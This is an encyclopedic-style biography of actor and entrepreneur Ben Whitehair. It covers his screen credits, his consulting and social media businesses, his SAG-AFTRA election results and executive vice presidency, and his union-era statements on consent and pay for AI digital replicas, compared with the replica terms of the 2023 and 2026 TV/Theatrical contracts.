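# Ben Whitehair: actor, entrepreneur and SAG-AFTRA officer

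## Ben Whitehair's acting career and businesses

Ben Whitehair is an American actor and business founder who served as executive vice president of SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, from 2021 to 2023. The Screen Actors Guild and the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists merged in 2012 to form the union, which has about 160,000 members, including actors, broadcasters and recording artists. An elected National Board governs the union between conventions, while local boards, such as the one in Los Angeles, oversee its branches. Convention delegates elect the executive vice president, the union's second-highest officer, to a two-year term. The executive vice president helps govern the union and stands in when the president is absent, according to CU Boulder's alumni profile *CU Alum Is Executive Vice President of SAG-AFTRA*. According to Whitehair's current CV, the National Board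 has 76 members and the convention has 435 delegates.

Most public information about Whitehair's work outside the union comes from him, through CVs, a casting résumé and the short biographies that podcasts and event hosts publish. The fullest outside account, a May 2023 profile in the Los Angeles Times, also rests largely on an interview with him. These sources are good evidence of what he did and roughly when, but much weaker evidence of how well it went.

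### From Colorado to Los Angeles

Whitehair grew up on a Colorado ranch as what he called a "homeschooled cowboy". He told the Los Angeles Times that he rode bulls, roped calves and showed sheep and dairy cows, and that when he became interested in technology, he sold his champion sheep to buy the parts for a computer.

Whitehair graduated from the University of Colorado Boulder in 2008 with a degree in political science and theatre. He belonged to the President's Leadership Class, a student leadership programme, and in 2003 he and other students made a series of campus advertisements about social accountability. He then helped turn their messages into the Colorado Creed, a student code of honour, integrity, accountability and respect for others. The university still used the creed twenty years later.

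In 2007 he interned for Diana DeGette, a Colorado congresswoman, and by graduation he was torn between government work in Washington and acting. His page on the casting site Actors Access, *Ben Whitehair*, lists "Worked for Congress" among his special skills. A friend from the leadership programme passed on the author Howard Thurman's advice to do whatever makes you come alive. For Whitehair that was performing, and he moved to Los Angeles.

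### Acting work

Whitehair earned his union card by playing a protester in the CBS crime series *CSI: Miami*. The Los Angeles Times calls it a SAG-AFTRA card, but it was almost certainly a Screen Actors Guild card, because the series ended in April 2012, days after the guild merged with AFTRA.

Whitehair lists 34 screen credits on Actors Access: 13 in television, 13 in film and 8 in web series. He gives the billing for each, which is a fair guide to the size of the part. A co-star usually has a few lines in one episode, a guest star has a larger share of an episode, and a recurring actor appears in more than one. Of the 13 television credits, five are co-star, two are guest-star and three are recurring roles. The other three are supporting roles in two Lifetime Christmas films and a large part in a pilot, a trial episode that a network uses to decide whether to order a series.

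A streaming guide, ScreenSearch's *Where to watch Ben Whitehair in the UK*, confirms the better-known titles and supplies most of the character names.

| Production | Role | Billing on Whitehair's résumé |
|---|---|---|
| *CSI: Miami* | Protester | Co-star |
| *Better Call Saul* | Sean | Recurring |
| *Grimm* | Officer Vick | Recurring |
| *Z Nation* | Finn | Guest star |
| *Law & Order: Organized Crime* | Officer Berkowitz | Co-star |
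| *NCIS: Origins* | Billy | Co-star |
| *Gold* | Banks, an FBI agent | Supporting |
| *Vengeance* | Officer Dan | Supporting |

Some of these roles drew on his ranch background. In *Z Nation*, a zombie series on Syfy, he played a cowboy and roped a zombie on camera. His leading roles are in smaller productions. He lists eight film leads, three of them in student films made at Chapman University and Loyola Marymount University. The best known of the eight is probably *Amelia 2.0*, which also features Ed Begley Jr.

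Profiles often credit Whitehair with "over 100 projects". On Actors Access, he says the count includes commercials, dubbing (recording new dialogue for a finished film or programme, usually in another language), looping (adding background voices or replacement lines after filming) "and more". Such work rarely earns an on-screen credit. During the pandemic, a podcast page, Working Actor's Journey's *Ben Whitehair Returns for a great discussion!*, said he had more than 50 credits on IMDb, the film and television database. The 34 named screen roles and the 20 theatre credits that he offers on request total 54. A total above 100 is believable for someone who also does voice work and commercials, but no public list adds up to it.

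Years before the 2023 profile, Whitehair won a big role that might have changed his career, in a Civil War pilot that never reached an audience. He told the Los Angeles Times that the network called it the best pilot it had seen in 20 years but did not pick it up, for reasons that had nothing to do with him. He did not name the show, but it was probably *Monsters of God*, which Rod Lurie made for the cable channel TNT, because that is the only pilot on Whitehair's résumé.

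Whitehair told the story to make the point that actors have little control over their careers. Casting offices had turned him down for being too good-looking and for not being good-looking enough. He teaches actors the business side of the work because he thinks it gives them back some control.

### The tuition company and Unison Solutions

By then he had been in business for years. While still a student, he co-founded a company with Will Seamans, who earned an economics degree at Boulder in 2006. The company helped students from outside Colorado qualify for in-state tuition, which at American state universities is much lower than what other students pay. Students from elsewhere can sometimes get the lower rate by proving that they have settled in the state, typically after a year.

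SAG-AFTRA says in its biography of Whitehair that a company he co-founded saved college students $30 million. The sum is presumably the difference between the two rates, added up across all clients, but the union doesn't give the number of students or any dates. If the difference was about $20,000 a year, $30 million would mean some 1,500 student-years at the lower rate, which a firm near a large campus could have reached over several years. However, the figure appears to come only from Whitehair's side.

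It is unclear whether this company was Unison Solutions. In an older CV, Whitehair writes of lessons learned "In my college business, Unison Solutions™ and recently at TSMA®". If Unison Solutions was the college business, the dates he gives for it on the same page, May 2017 to November 2021, make no sense, because they begin nine years after he graduated. But the phrase could also list three ventures (a tuition company in college, a later firm called Unison Solutions, and TSMA), in which case the dates are plausible.

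Other evidence supports the list. In the newer CV Whitehair describes Unison Solutions as a management consulting firm, where he coached more than 100 executives and managers and ran clients' annual planning. In December 2023 Fearless, a Baltimore software company, announced that it had bought a Denver firm called Unison. Its press release, published in The Baltimore Times as *Expands People Development Capabilities Part of Future Growth Strategy* (2023), describes a consultancy in "people and organizational development" that Seamans founded in 2018, and does not mention tuition. So Whitehair and Seamans probably built two businesses together, a decade apart. The second may have grown out of the first, and Colorado's company register might show whether it did.

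Neither the press release nor Alanah Nichole Davis's report for Technical.ly, a technology news site, which OrangeSlices AI republished as *Unison has been acquired by Fearless*, mentions Whitehair. The omission is only weak evidence against his claim to be a co-founder, because by his own dates he had left two years earlier, and companies announcing a sale tend to quote the people who are staying. Whitehair also writes in his CV that he grew the firm to a 21-person team that Fearless then acquired, but 21 is the number Seamans gave at the time of the sale. The figure therefore describes Unison two years after Whitehair's stated departure, and its size when he left is unknown.

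### Working.Actor

Whitehair started Working.Actor, an online business academy for actors, with Joel A. Barker, an actor, director and screenwriter. The academy publishes guides to preparing marketing materials, finding an agent, building relationships and booking jobs. Whitehair had already co-founded another venture for actors, LA Actors Tweetup, according to an earlier podcast page, Working Actor's Journey's *Ep #11*. The name suggests meetings that actors arranged over Twitter.

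The free e-book that Whitehair and Barker wrote to promote the academy illustrates its teaching. They argue that actors who want to be paid are running a business and should think like its chief executive, because the people hiring them already treat acting as a business. They note that an hour of high-end television drama costs $5 million to $7 million to make. They consider "working actor" an inadequate goal, since someone earning a dollar a year from acting would meet it. Instead, they advise readers to set a target income, after the agent's 10 per cent and the manager's 10 to 15 per cent, and then ask whether they would be satisfied earning it entirely from corporate videos.

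In their chapter on branding, Whitehair and Barker argue that actors who fear typecasting lose work by presenting themselves as able to play anything. They reason that a casting director with plenty of choice will pass over someone who is 80 per cent right for five roles and hire the person who is exactly right for one. They advise actors to identify the type of person they come across as in any part, such as a confident leader or a bumbling idiot, build photographs and clips around it, and pursue shows that cast such people.

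All of this advice comes from experience, and the e-book, which was meant to bring in customers, has no figures on how the academy's students fared. Still, some of the advice is sober. The authors call the "big break" a myth and warn that reaching one's goals may take decades. Whitehair said, "It's called show business, not show art," when he argued for business training in the alumni profile.

### TSMA Consulting and the UCLA class

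TSMA (The Social Media Advantage) was the largest of his businesses for which figures exist. It managed social media accounts, mainly on Instagram, and sold follower growth. It had packages for actors, dancers, singers and other performers, and also offered services to companies, according to a SAG-AFTRA listing that offered the firm's services to union members.

Whitehair dates his time at TSMA from May 2018 to December 2024. He writes that revenue rose tenfold, to "significant 7-figures", that staff grew from 3 to more than 50 in three countries, and that the firm served over 6,000 clients. For more than 320 accounts, it produced over 50,000 posts and other items, which brought in 12 million new followers and 150 million impressions, or views. That averages about 37,500 new followers per account and about 3,000 views per item, which is solid for a working performer's account but small for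 a celebrity's. TSMA was a private company, and no published financial accounts support any of these numbers.

Sources give Whitehair different titles at the firm. SAG-AFTRA and CU Boulder call him chief operating officer, and his CV lists that title for the whole six and a half years. Two other biographies, Secret Actor Society's *Ben Whitehair* and Lystn's *88- Ben Whitehair on How to Be An Influencer Online*, call him chief information officer, while Working Actor's Journey calls him a co-founder. A change of job during that time would explain the two officer titles, since people often put only their last title on a CV.

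The co-founder label matters more because Whitehair also writes that he co-founded "three multi-million-dollar companies". These are most likely the tuition company, Unison Solutions and TSMA, but in the TSMA entry he says only that he worked with its chief executive, whom Secret Actor Society identifies as Ryan Walker. He also doesn't explain whether "multi-million-dollar" refers to yearly revenue, lifetime revenue or sale value. Seven-figure revenue would fit the description for TSMA, but there is no public information to check it against for the other two companies.

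According to the same Secret Actor Society biography, Whitehair co-created and taught a graduate class at the University of California, Los Angeles, on social media and the business of entertainment. The subject fits his expertise, so the claim may well be right. But it is best treated as unconfirmed, because the biography gives no date, department or course title and includes a discount code for TSMA, and Whitehair leaves the class out of both CVs.

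### Work since December 2024

After TSMA, Whitehair moved into running other people's organisations. In January 2025 he became executive director of Calling All Crows, a nonprofit founded by the musician Chadwick Stokes and Sybil Gallagher to draw music fans into feminist causes. It works with touring artists and venues, and it trains concertgoers and festival staff to step in when they see harassment. Pollstar, a concert industry trade publication, reported the appointment in *Ben Whitehair Appointed Executive Director Of Calling All Crows*, but the claims about his results rest on his own account. Whitehair writes that he cut operating costs by about 30 per cent, handled the final reporting on a $750,000 grant from Spotify and started a scheme for paid volunteers at festivals. He left in April 2026.

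He has continued to act, or at least to look for acting work. His casting page includes a 2025 demo reel and lists agents or managers in California, Colorado and New Mexico. One of his more recent credits is *NCIS: Origins*, which began in 2024.

Since September 2026, Whitehair has been part-time chief operating officer of 5280 Gymnastics, a youth gymnastics business with two sites in Colorado, and he is advertising for similar work elsewhere. He writes that the aim is for the gym to run without its owner being involved in every decision. For now, this involves job descriptions, a staff handbook, rules for approving expenses and a new website. He built the gym's first website about 20 years ago.

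## Union committees, boards and the executive vice presidency

Whitehair held elected posts in SAG-AFTRA for most of the decade from 2015, usually as a convention delegate and for two years as executive vice president. He and the union also describe him as a former member of its national and Los Angeles boards, but this is harder to confirm because he lost every race he entered for a board seat in 2015, 2017 and 2019.

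### Los Angeles elections

Every two years, union members in Los Angeles elect their Local Board, some members of the National Board, and delegates to the national convention. Each voter can choose as many candidates as there are seats. The results below come from SAG-AFTRA's counts for 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2023.

| Year | Los Angeles Local Board | National Board | Convention delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
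| 2015 | Lost, 3,125 votes | Lost, 2,762 votes | Won, 2,410 votes |
| 2017 | Lost, 2,696 votes | Did not run | Won, 2,040 votes |
| 2019 | Lost, 3,137 votes | Did not run | Won, 2,159 votes |
| 2023 | Did not run | Did not run | Won, 2,446 votes |

Whitehair came closest to a board seat in 2015, when he finished 49th in a race for 41 local seats, 123 votes behind the last winner. He missed by 400 votes in 2017 and by 412 in 2019. Famous actors such as Martin Sheen and Matthew Modine received the most votes in these elections, and with more than 60 candidates on each ballot, many voters probably recognised few of the other names.

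Becoming a delegate was much easier, because Los Angeles actors elect well over 100. Delegates choose the vice presidents and debate the union's policies and constitution at the convention.

In his candidate statement for SAG-AFTRA's 2019 voter guide, Whitehair described his work "as a board member", although he had lost in both previous elections. He had most likely sat on the boards as an alternate. Los Angeles delegates are also alternate National Board members, and the union can call on them when the city's regular members cannot attend (SAG-AFTRA, 2021). In some circumstances, delegates can also stand in on the Local Board.

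Another delegate, the stunt performer Pete Antico, described his position in similar terms. He lost both his board races in 2017 and won only a delegate's seat, yet in the 2019 guide he called himself "Current Local Board/National Board Alternate". Whitehair may instead have filled a seat that someone gave up mid-term. He could also have won a seat before 2015, but that would not explain why he called himself a board member four years later. So he probably served on both boards, as the union says, but without winning a board seat in those three Los Angeles elections.

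### NextGen Performers and other committees

Whitehair was the founding chair of NextGen Performers, a committee for younger union members. He was leading it by July 2019 and was still its chair in August 2021. Ellen Crawford, an actor who chaired the union's National Organizing Committee, wrote in SAG-AFTRA's *Voter's Guide and Voting Instructions for the 2021 Los Angeles Local Election* (2021) that she had been "instrumental" in establishing NextGen Performers.

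In the same guide, Whitehair said his mission as chair was to educate younger members and get them involved in the union. The committee was also part of his 2019 campaign, in which he promised better contracts for online productions and fewer obstacles for members who wanted to make their own films and shows. He did not say in either statement how many young members the committee had drawn in.

NextGen Performers is the only committee that SAG-AFTRA says he chaired. In its profile of him as executive vice president, the union lists him as having served on more than a dozen committees, and names these five:

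- the Executive Committee
- the Governance Review Committee
- the Government Affairs and Public Policy Committee
- the Innovation and New Technology Committee
- the President's Task Force for Education, Outreach and Engagement

The union does not give dates for this service or describe what he did on each committee. He probably sat on the Executive Committee because of his office, since all ten national officers belong to it on SAG-AFTRA's list of the 2023–2025 National Board. Other people led at least some of this work. The actor Stacey Travis, for example, co-chaired the government affairs committee in 2021. Whitehair's place on the technology committee shows he took part in the union's discussions of new technology, but not that he directed its policy.

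### The 2021 election

By 2021 Whitehair was a leader of Unite for Strength, the faction that ran the union, according to Robb (2021), who covered the election for the trade publication Deadline. Backstage's *Gabrielle Carteris Reelected SAG-AFTRA President* noted after the previous election that Unite for Strength had dominated SAG-AFTRA since the 2012 merger. Its rival, MembershipFirst, was strongest in Los Angeles and accused the leadership of accepting weak contracts.

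Their most bitter dispute in 2021 was over health insurance. That January, the trustees of the SAG-AFTRA Health Plan, which faced large deficits, made it harder to qualify for coverage. LaborPress reported that one contested change stopped counting some earnings from residuals, the payments performers receive when companies reuse their work. This hurt older performers in particular, because many of them live more on past work than on new jobs.

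MembershipFirst candidates said that between 8,000 and 12,000 people had lost their insurance. Some counted only older performers, while others counted everyone. They blamed the union's leaders because the union appoints trustees to the plan and negotiates the contracts that fund it. The trustees replied that the plan could not have survived without the changes, and they denied a lawsuit's claim that the new rules discriminated by age.

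Unite for Strength candidates defended the leadership's bargaining record. One of them, Jenny O'Hara, credited the faction and its allies with more than $1 billion in contract gains, including $318 million in 2020. Even if that figure is right, the complaint about insurance could still be valid, because a health plan can run short if medical costs rise faster than contributions.

Whitehair ran for the Los Angeles Local Board again that summer. He agreed that the union needed change, including better healthcare, but told members they deserved "solutions and action, not just anger and complaining". MembershipFirst won 31 of the 41 local seats for actors and 11 of the 14 National Board seats open in the city, according to Deadline's *Jodi Long Elected President Of SAG-AFTRA's L.A. Local*. Deadline did not report whether Whitehair won one of the other ten local seats. If he did, he had held the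 seat for six weeks when he became executive vice president.

The national vote closed on 2 September. Fran Drescher of Unite for Strength beat Modine, the MembershipFirst candidate, for president by 16,958 votes to 15,371. But Joely Fisher of MembershipFirst became secretary-treasurer, with 18,547 votes to Anthony Rapp's 13,593, as SAG-AFTRA (2021) reported in its members' magazine. At least 3,176 people voted for Fisher but not for Modine. About 26 per cent of members returned their ballots.

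Convention delegates elected the union's vice presidents as their first order of business on Saturday 16 October, choosing Whitehair as executive vice president. The convention met online from 15 to 18 October because of the pandemic. It had 480 delegates from across the country, according to Georgia Entertainment's *SAG-AFTRA Opens Fifth Convention*. Whitehair succeeded Rebecca Damon, a New York actor who had held the office since April 2016.

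Unite for Strength and its allies won all eight vice presidencies that day, including Whitehair's. Three of the other seven winners ran unopposed. In its magazine, the union did not give a vote count for Whitehair's race or say whether anyone ran against him.

The voting system helped him. Los Angeles has nearly half of the union's members, and MembershipFirst had just won a landslide there, but at the convention Whitehair could draw on support from delegates from the rest of the country, where his faction was stronger.

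### Work as executive vice president

The executive vice presidency was unpaid. In his first message to members, *A Letter from the Executive Vice President*, Whitehair (2021) called it a privilege to volunteer his time. He warned that mergers were leaving performers with fewer and more powerful employers, and he expected fights over streaming and over exclusivity terms, which stop actors from taking other work. He asked each member to talk to one new person a week about unions.

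On 24 October 2021, eight days after his election, Whitehair attended a candlelight vigil in Burbank for Halyna Hutchins, the cinematographer fatally shot with a prop gun on the set of the film *Rust*. In June 2022 he co-led SAG-AFTRA's delegation to the convention of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, in Philadelphia. The delegation won support for resolutions on fair pay for recording artists, the use of union workers and the safety of broadcasters. Later that year he met performers' unions from other countries at a gathering of the International Federation of Actors.

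Much of his effort went into explaining the union to its members. He co-hosted its podcast and contributed to its livestreams and Member Toolkit, though how much he contributed to these is unclear. In his summer 2022 letter, he said he had recently phoned the union from a set to check what to look for in his contract, and he urged other members to do the same. He had also corrected a fellow member who had heard that streaming work did not pay residuals.

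Whitehair wrote most concretely about the problem of self-tapes, auditions that actors record themselves and submit instead of attending in person. Self-tapes became routine during the pandemic. They save actors a trip, but actors have to find someone to read the other parts, then film the scene and send it in, often at short notice. Some requests were also dangerous. In his spring 2022 letter, Whitehair wrote that he had once been asked to tape an audition while driving.

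The union won its first limits on such requests in the 2022 Commercials Contracts, its agreements with advertisers. Employers could no longer ask actors auditioning for commercials to do anything unsafe, film in several locations or change camera angles. They also had to send the script pages at least 24 hours ahead. Other gains included higher contributions to the health and pension plans and an end to performers of colour having to do their own hair and make-up.

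Whitehair thanked the negotiating committee and the union's staff for these terms and did not claim to have negotiated them himself. He contributed by publicising the problem and explaining how members could help solve it. He argued that because contracts last for years, the union needs to hear complaints between negotiations so it can turn them into demands at the next round.

The new rules applied only to commercials, not to the film and television auditions that Whitehair and many other members depended on. He called the rules a possible blueprint for later agreements. The union won limits on film and television self-tapes in the contract that ended the 2023 strike.

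### The 2023 strike and the end of his term

In his letter at the end of 2022, Whitehair asked members to attend meetings on wages and working conditions, where they could say what they wanted from the coming talks on the TV/Theatrical contract. This contract covers film, television and streaming work, and the union negotiates it with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. Whitehair then sat on the union's negotiating committee for those talks.

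Talks began on 7 June 2023. The two sides extended the old contract's expiry date from 30 June to 12 July but still could not agree. Performers went on strike on 14 July over pay, streaming residuals, the use of AI and other issues. Film and television writers had been on strike since May, so most scripted production in the United States stopped.

The union held its regular elections during the strike. In September, members re-elected Drescher and Fisher, and Los Angeles members again chose Whitehair as a convention delegate, for a term ending in 2025. He did not run for either board. The vice presidents stayed in office until the next convention, which SAG-AFTRA (2023) had scheduled for 21 to 23 October.

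On 21 October 2023 the delegates elected Linda Powell, previously first vice president of the New York local, to succeed Whitehair. It is unclear whether he had sought a second term. His term ran from 16 October 2021 to 21 October 2023, though his CV gives September dates, probably because the president and secretary-treasurer take office that month.

He therefore left office before the strike ended. Contract talks had resumed on 2 October, but the AMPTP broke them off on 11 October, and they did not restart until 24 October, three days after Powell's election. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 8 November, and the strike ended just after midnight. Members ratified the contract in December with about 78 per cent in favour.

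Whitehair was probably still on the negotiating committee when it reached the deal, though there is no firm confirmation of this. Many of its members held no national office, so losing the vice presidency did not in itself disqualify him, and the union had good reason not to replace an experienced negotiator in the last weeks of a strike.

Whitehair writes in his CV that he helped to secure a contract worth over $1 billion, a figure that matches the union's own valuation of the whole agreement. As a committee member during the June and July talks, he took part in the union's bargaining, even if he left before the final sessions. But he was one of many people on the committee, and the union's chief negotiator was Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its national executive director. The outcome doesn't show which gains, if any, were due to Whitehair.

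He did not move from the vice presidency to another national post. The union's list of National Board members for 2023 to 2025 does not include him, and his only known elected position in the union during those years was his delegate's seat.

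## What Whitehair has said about AI and performers

Whitehair's known public statements on AI date from his time as executive vice president, between summer 2022 and September 2023. Most concern digital replicas, which are copies of a performer's voice or likeness made with digital technology such as AI. He argued that performers could profit from replicas as long as producers asked their permission and paid them. He has no known public position on wider risks from AI.

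### Statements in 2022 and 2023

Whitehair's earliest statement appears in *Entertainment in the Age of AI* (2022), a SAG-AFTRA magazine article about deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio of real people). He said that new technology had "historically provided incredible new opportunities for our members", but that the union had to be "deeply mindful of the associated risks".

The union gave examples of both in the rest of the article. Software could make an actor look younger without hours of make-up, and members could license their voices for the foreign-language release of a film. But distributors of foreign films could also use AI versions of the original actors' voices instead of hiring SAG-AFTRA members to dub the films. Whitehair lists dubbing among his credits, so this threatened work he did himself.

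The union was most worried about non-union contracts, in which some AI companies wanted the right to use a performer's voice or likeness forever, without further payment or giving the performer a say over individual uses. Having no contract could be just as bad. The Canadian voice actor Beverly Standing recorded material for a company based in Scotland, supposedly for translations. In 2021 she sued TikTok's owner, ByteDance, alleging that it had used the recordings for the app's text-to-speech voice, and the case later settled. SAG-AFTRA said its own AI contracts gave performers the right to refuse uses, limits on what companies could do with the material, appropriate pay, safe storage and a way to opt out later.

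Whitehair made his fullest argument in a letter to members in the magazine's spring 2023 issue, shortly before SAG-AFTRA's talks with the studios began. He wrote that the union had always embraced new technology. If AI could scan performers' bodies or use their voices, he wrote, "we can potentially do multiple projects more or less at the same time", and demand for their skills would grow.

Whitehair saw a risk that AI would use the scans without consent and, "crucially, without appropriate compensation". He described a "dystopian world" in which computers learned to act and nobody could tell the difference. He promised that the union would fight for "more work and more income for each member" in all of its 700 contracts.

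He and Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, also co-hosted a livestreamed panel on generative AI that was later replayed as a podcast episode. SAG-AFTRA gives no date for the episode, but the panel probably met in the first half of 2023, because it discussed what the union would seek in upcoming negotiations. The guests included Crispin Freeman and Sarah Elmaleh, who have both voiced characters in popular video games.

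The panel discussed lost work, consent, pay and why AI should be a mandatory subject of bargaining. American labour law requires employers to negotiate over mandatory subjects, such as wages, but lets them refuse to discuss others. The union quotes Elmaleh but not Whitehair in its summary of the episode, so the summary is evidence that he helped bring the issue to members, but not of what he said about it.

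In late September 2023, more than two months into the performers' strike, Whitehair told CU Boulder that AI was "at the heart of a lot of what we're fighting for". He denied that the union was refusing to adapt and said it wanted only "informed consent and compensation". He said performers needed to know if a company was scanning them, feeding them into an AI model or changing what they said.

A brief search found no later statement by Whitehair on AI. It did not cover his own websites or social media accounts, so he may have said more since the strike.

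Whitehair made all these statements as a union officer, so it is hard to separate his own views from SAG-AFTRA's. The 2022 quotation appeared alongside similar ones from the union's president and lawyers, and the union already had a policy of calling for consent and pay. His hope that performers could work on several projects at once may be more personal, though the union had also written that members might earn money from an AI voice or avatar. He came closest to speaking for himself in the CU Boulder interview, where he went from describing what SAG-AFTRA wanted to saying "I need to get paid for my work".

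### Why he asked for consent and pay

Together, the letter and the interview argue that a replica can help or harm a performer, depending on who controls it and who gets the money. Performers can only be in one place at a time, which limits how much they can work, but a performer who controls a replica could take several jobs at once and earn a fee for each. If a producer can use the replica without asking or paying, the performer loses work. Whitehair therefore wanted the union to bargain over control and payment rather than seek a ban, which would have removed the extra income along with the risk.

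This works well for the performer whose replica is in demand, but less well for everyone else. Suppose that Ana, Carl and Dee each expect to play a small part in a different show for $1,000. If Ana instead lets the producers use her replica in all three shows for full pay each time, she earns the whole $3,000, and Carl and Dee earn nothing. Nobody has copied Carl or Dee or broken a rule on consent or pay. Without those earnings, Carl and Dee could also lose their health insurance.

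The result is worse if producers pay less for a replica than for a performance in person. Suppose Ana gets her full fee for the part she plays in person and half the fee for each of the two her replica plays. She earns $2,000, so she still has a good reason to agree, but the three actors together are $1,000 worse off. If she refuses, the producers can make Carl the same offer.

One possible answer in Whitehair's letter is that demand will grow. If replicas make shows cheaper and producers spend the savings on making more shows, Carl and Dee could find other parts, provided those parts go to people rather than to more replicas. Whitehair gave no evidence that this would happen. If it doesn't, consent and pay cannot provide the "more work and more income for each member" that he promised. The union could protect Carl and Dee more directly by limiting how many parts a replica may play, or by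 requiring its own consent as well as Ana's. Whitehair did not propose either in his known statements.

His fear that computers would learn to act raises separate questions about consent and pay. A replica copies one person, so it is clear whose permission a producer needs, but an AI system trained on thousands of performances might create a character who looks like none of the actors in them. It is much harder to say which of those actors should be able to refuse, and each one's share of any payment could be tiny.

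### The 2023 and 2026 contracts

The TV/Theatrical contract that ended the 2023 strike met Whitehair's central demand. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Gains* lists informed consent and pay for digital replicas among the contract's terms. Producers also need a real performer's consent to use their recognisable features in a synthetic performer, a character made entirely with generative AI.

But the contract gave performers weaker protection when it came to the opportunity Whitehair had described to members. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, distinguishes between "employment-based" replicas, which producers create in connection with a performer's job, and "independently created" ones. The second kind might be a replica that a performer already has and can hire out, which is close to Whitehair's idea of doing several projects at once. Producers needed the performer's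 consent to use it and had to contribute to the union's benefit funds, but the contract set no minimum fee, so it would have allowed Ana's half-price replica.

The union returned to this and other gaps in 2026. The table compares the main rules, using the *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which the Association of Talent Agents prepared for its members.

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
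|---|---|---|
| Replicas made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protections as other employment-based replicas |
| Changing a performance with a replica | No new consent needed if the change stays within what the performer's work was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" to be | Same rule, but "scripted" means a script the performer had received by the last day they performed the scene |
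| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Independently created replicas | Consent needed, fee negotiable | Minimum fee at the day performer rate, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them |
| Synthetic performers | Producer must notify the union and bargain | Same duty on a strict schedule, with new limits on use and possible damages |

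Two of the 2023 rules fell short of what Whitehair had asked for in the CU Boulder interview. He wanted performers to know and agree when a company changed what they said. But a producer could dub performers into another language without asking them, or could try to justify a change by pointing to a script the performer had never seen.

The 2026 contract also bars producers from using a performer's replica during a strike if the performer could refuse to work during that strike and the use requires consent. Without this rule, a studio might have kept filming with replicas of striking performers.

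The contracts differ most from Whitehair's position on AI training. He said a company that trains an AI model on performers should need their consent and should pay them. Under the 2026 contract, a producer that licenses performances for AI training must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". Performers cannot veto the licence and are not guaranteed a share of the money.

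Even this duty applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the producer for the licence and uses the performances to train a generative AI system that it sells to the public. A studio that trained its own system for internal use would not have to tell the union under this rule. The agents' summary usually gives the 2023 rule that a new term replaces, but it gives none for training, so the duty was probably new in 2026.

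### Members who wanted stronger protections

The National Board and the negotiating committee recommended the 2023 contract to members, according to the union's ratification booklet (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). Turnout was 38.15 per cent, according to SAG-AFTRA, and about 78 per cent of voters approved the deal, so about 8 per cent of eligible members voted against it. The result does not show how many of them did so because of AI, and Whitehair's own opinion of the final AI terms is not known.

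Under the 2023 contract, a producer who wanted to give a part to a synthetic performer had to notify the union and bargain, but did not need its consent. Some critics thought that setting rules for synthetic performers amounted to permitting them, and that the union should have refused to do it. Justine Bateman, an actor and director who had advised the union on AI during the talks, was a prominent critic of the terms.

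There was also a case against relying on individual consent. An actor who refuses to let a producer make a replica may lose the part to someone who agrees, and few actors can afford to turn down work, so their consent means less. Whitehair's view that actors have little control over their careers supports this objection.

The union's leaders replied that they could not stop the technology, so having rules for it was better than having none. In its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, SAG-AFTRA called the 2023 terms "an important starting point" that it could build on in the next negotiations, two and a half years later.

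A contract can limit how the companies that sign it use AI, even though the leaders were right that it couldn't stop AI from developing. SAG-AFTRA had already won such limits elsewhere. By 2022, according to the union, its agreements for audiobooks, video games, commercials and some other work banned digital replicas unless both the performer and the union consented. Under such a rule, the union could protect Carl and Dee even if Ana said yes. However, the union writes some of its agreements itself and offers them to producers, which is much easier than winning the same terms from the AMPTP.

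Holding out for a ban on replicas in 2023 would probably have prolonged the strike, and Whitehair told CU Boulder that members were already losing jobs and homes. Non-union producers could also have kept using replicas and undercut the companies that had agreed to stop. The union's leaders had good reasons to settle for requiring consent and pay, even though this did little for performers who lost work to someone else's replica.

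The 2026 contract partly fulfills their promise to build on the first deal. It sets a minimum fee for independently created replicas, so producers can no longer use Ana's replica for half the day performer rate. But they can still use it in all three shows if she agrees, so Carl and Dee are no better off.

The new terms on synthetic performers don't help them either. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* also reported that producers accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They said they did not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" to the production. It is unclear whether saving money would count as significant value. A digital replica may count as a human performance for this purpose, so the clause gives actors some protection against invented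 performers but none against replicas of other actors. If the union thinks a producer has broken the terms, it can go to arbitration and seek more in damages than a human performer would have earned.

### The current contract and the NO FAKES Act

The 2026 contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members ratified it on 4 June with 91.42 per cent in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), but only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted, according to Dalton's Associated Press report *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against digital replicas made without consent, was stalled in the Senate as of 30 September 2026. Senator Chris Coons and colleagues from both parties introduced the current version on 20 May (U.S. Senate, *S. 4591*, 2026),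 and Representative María Elvira Salazar announced a matching House bill that week in *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act to Defend* (2026). SAG-AFTRA delegates spoke for a resolution on the act at the AFL-CIO convention in June (SAG-AFTRA, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee then approved the bill unanimously, according to co-sponsor Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026). But on 30 September Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cited Politico. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.
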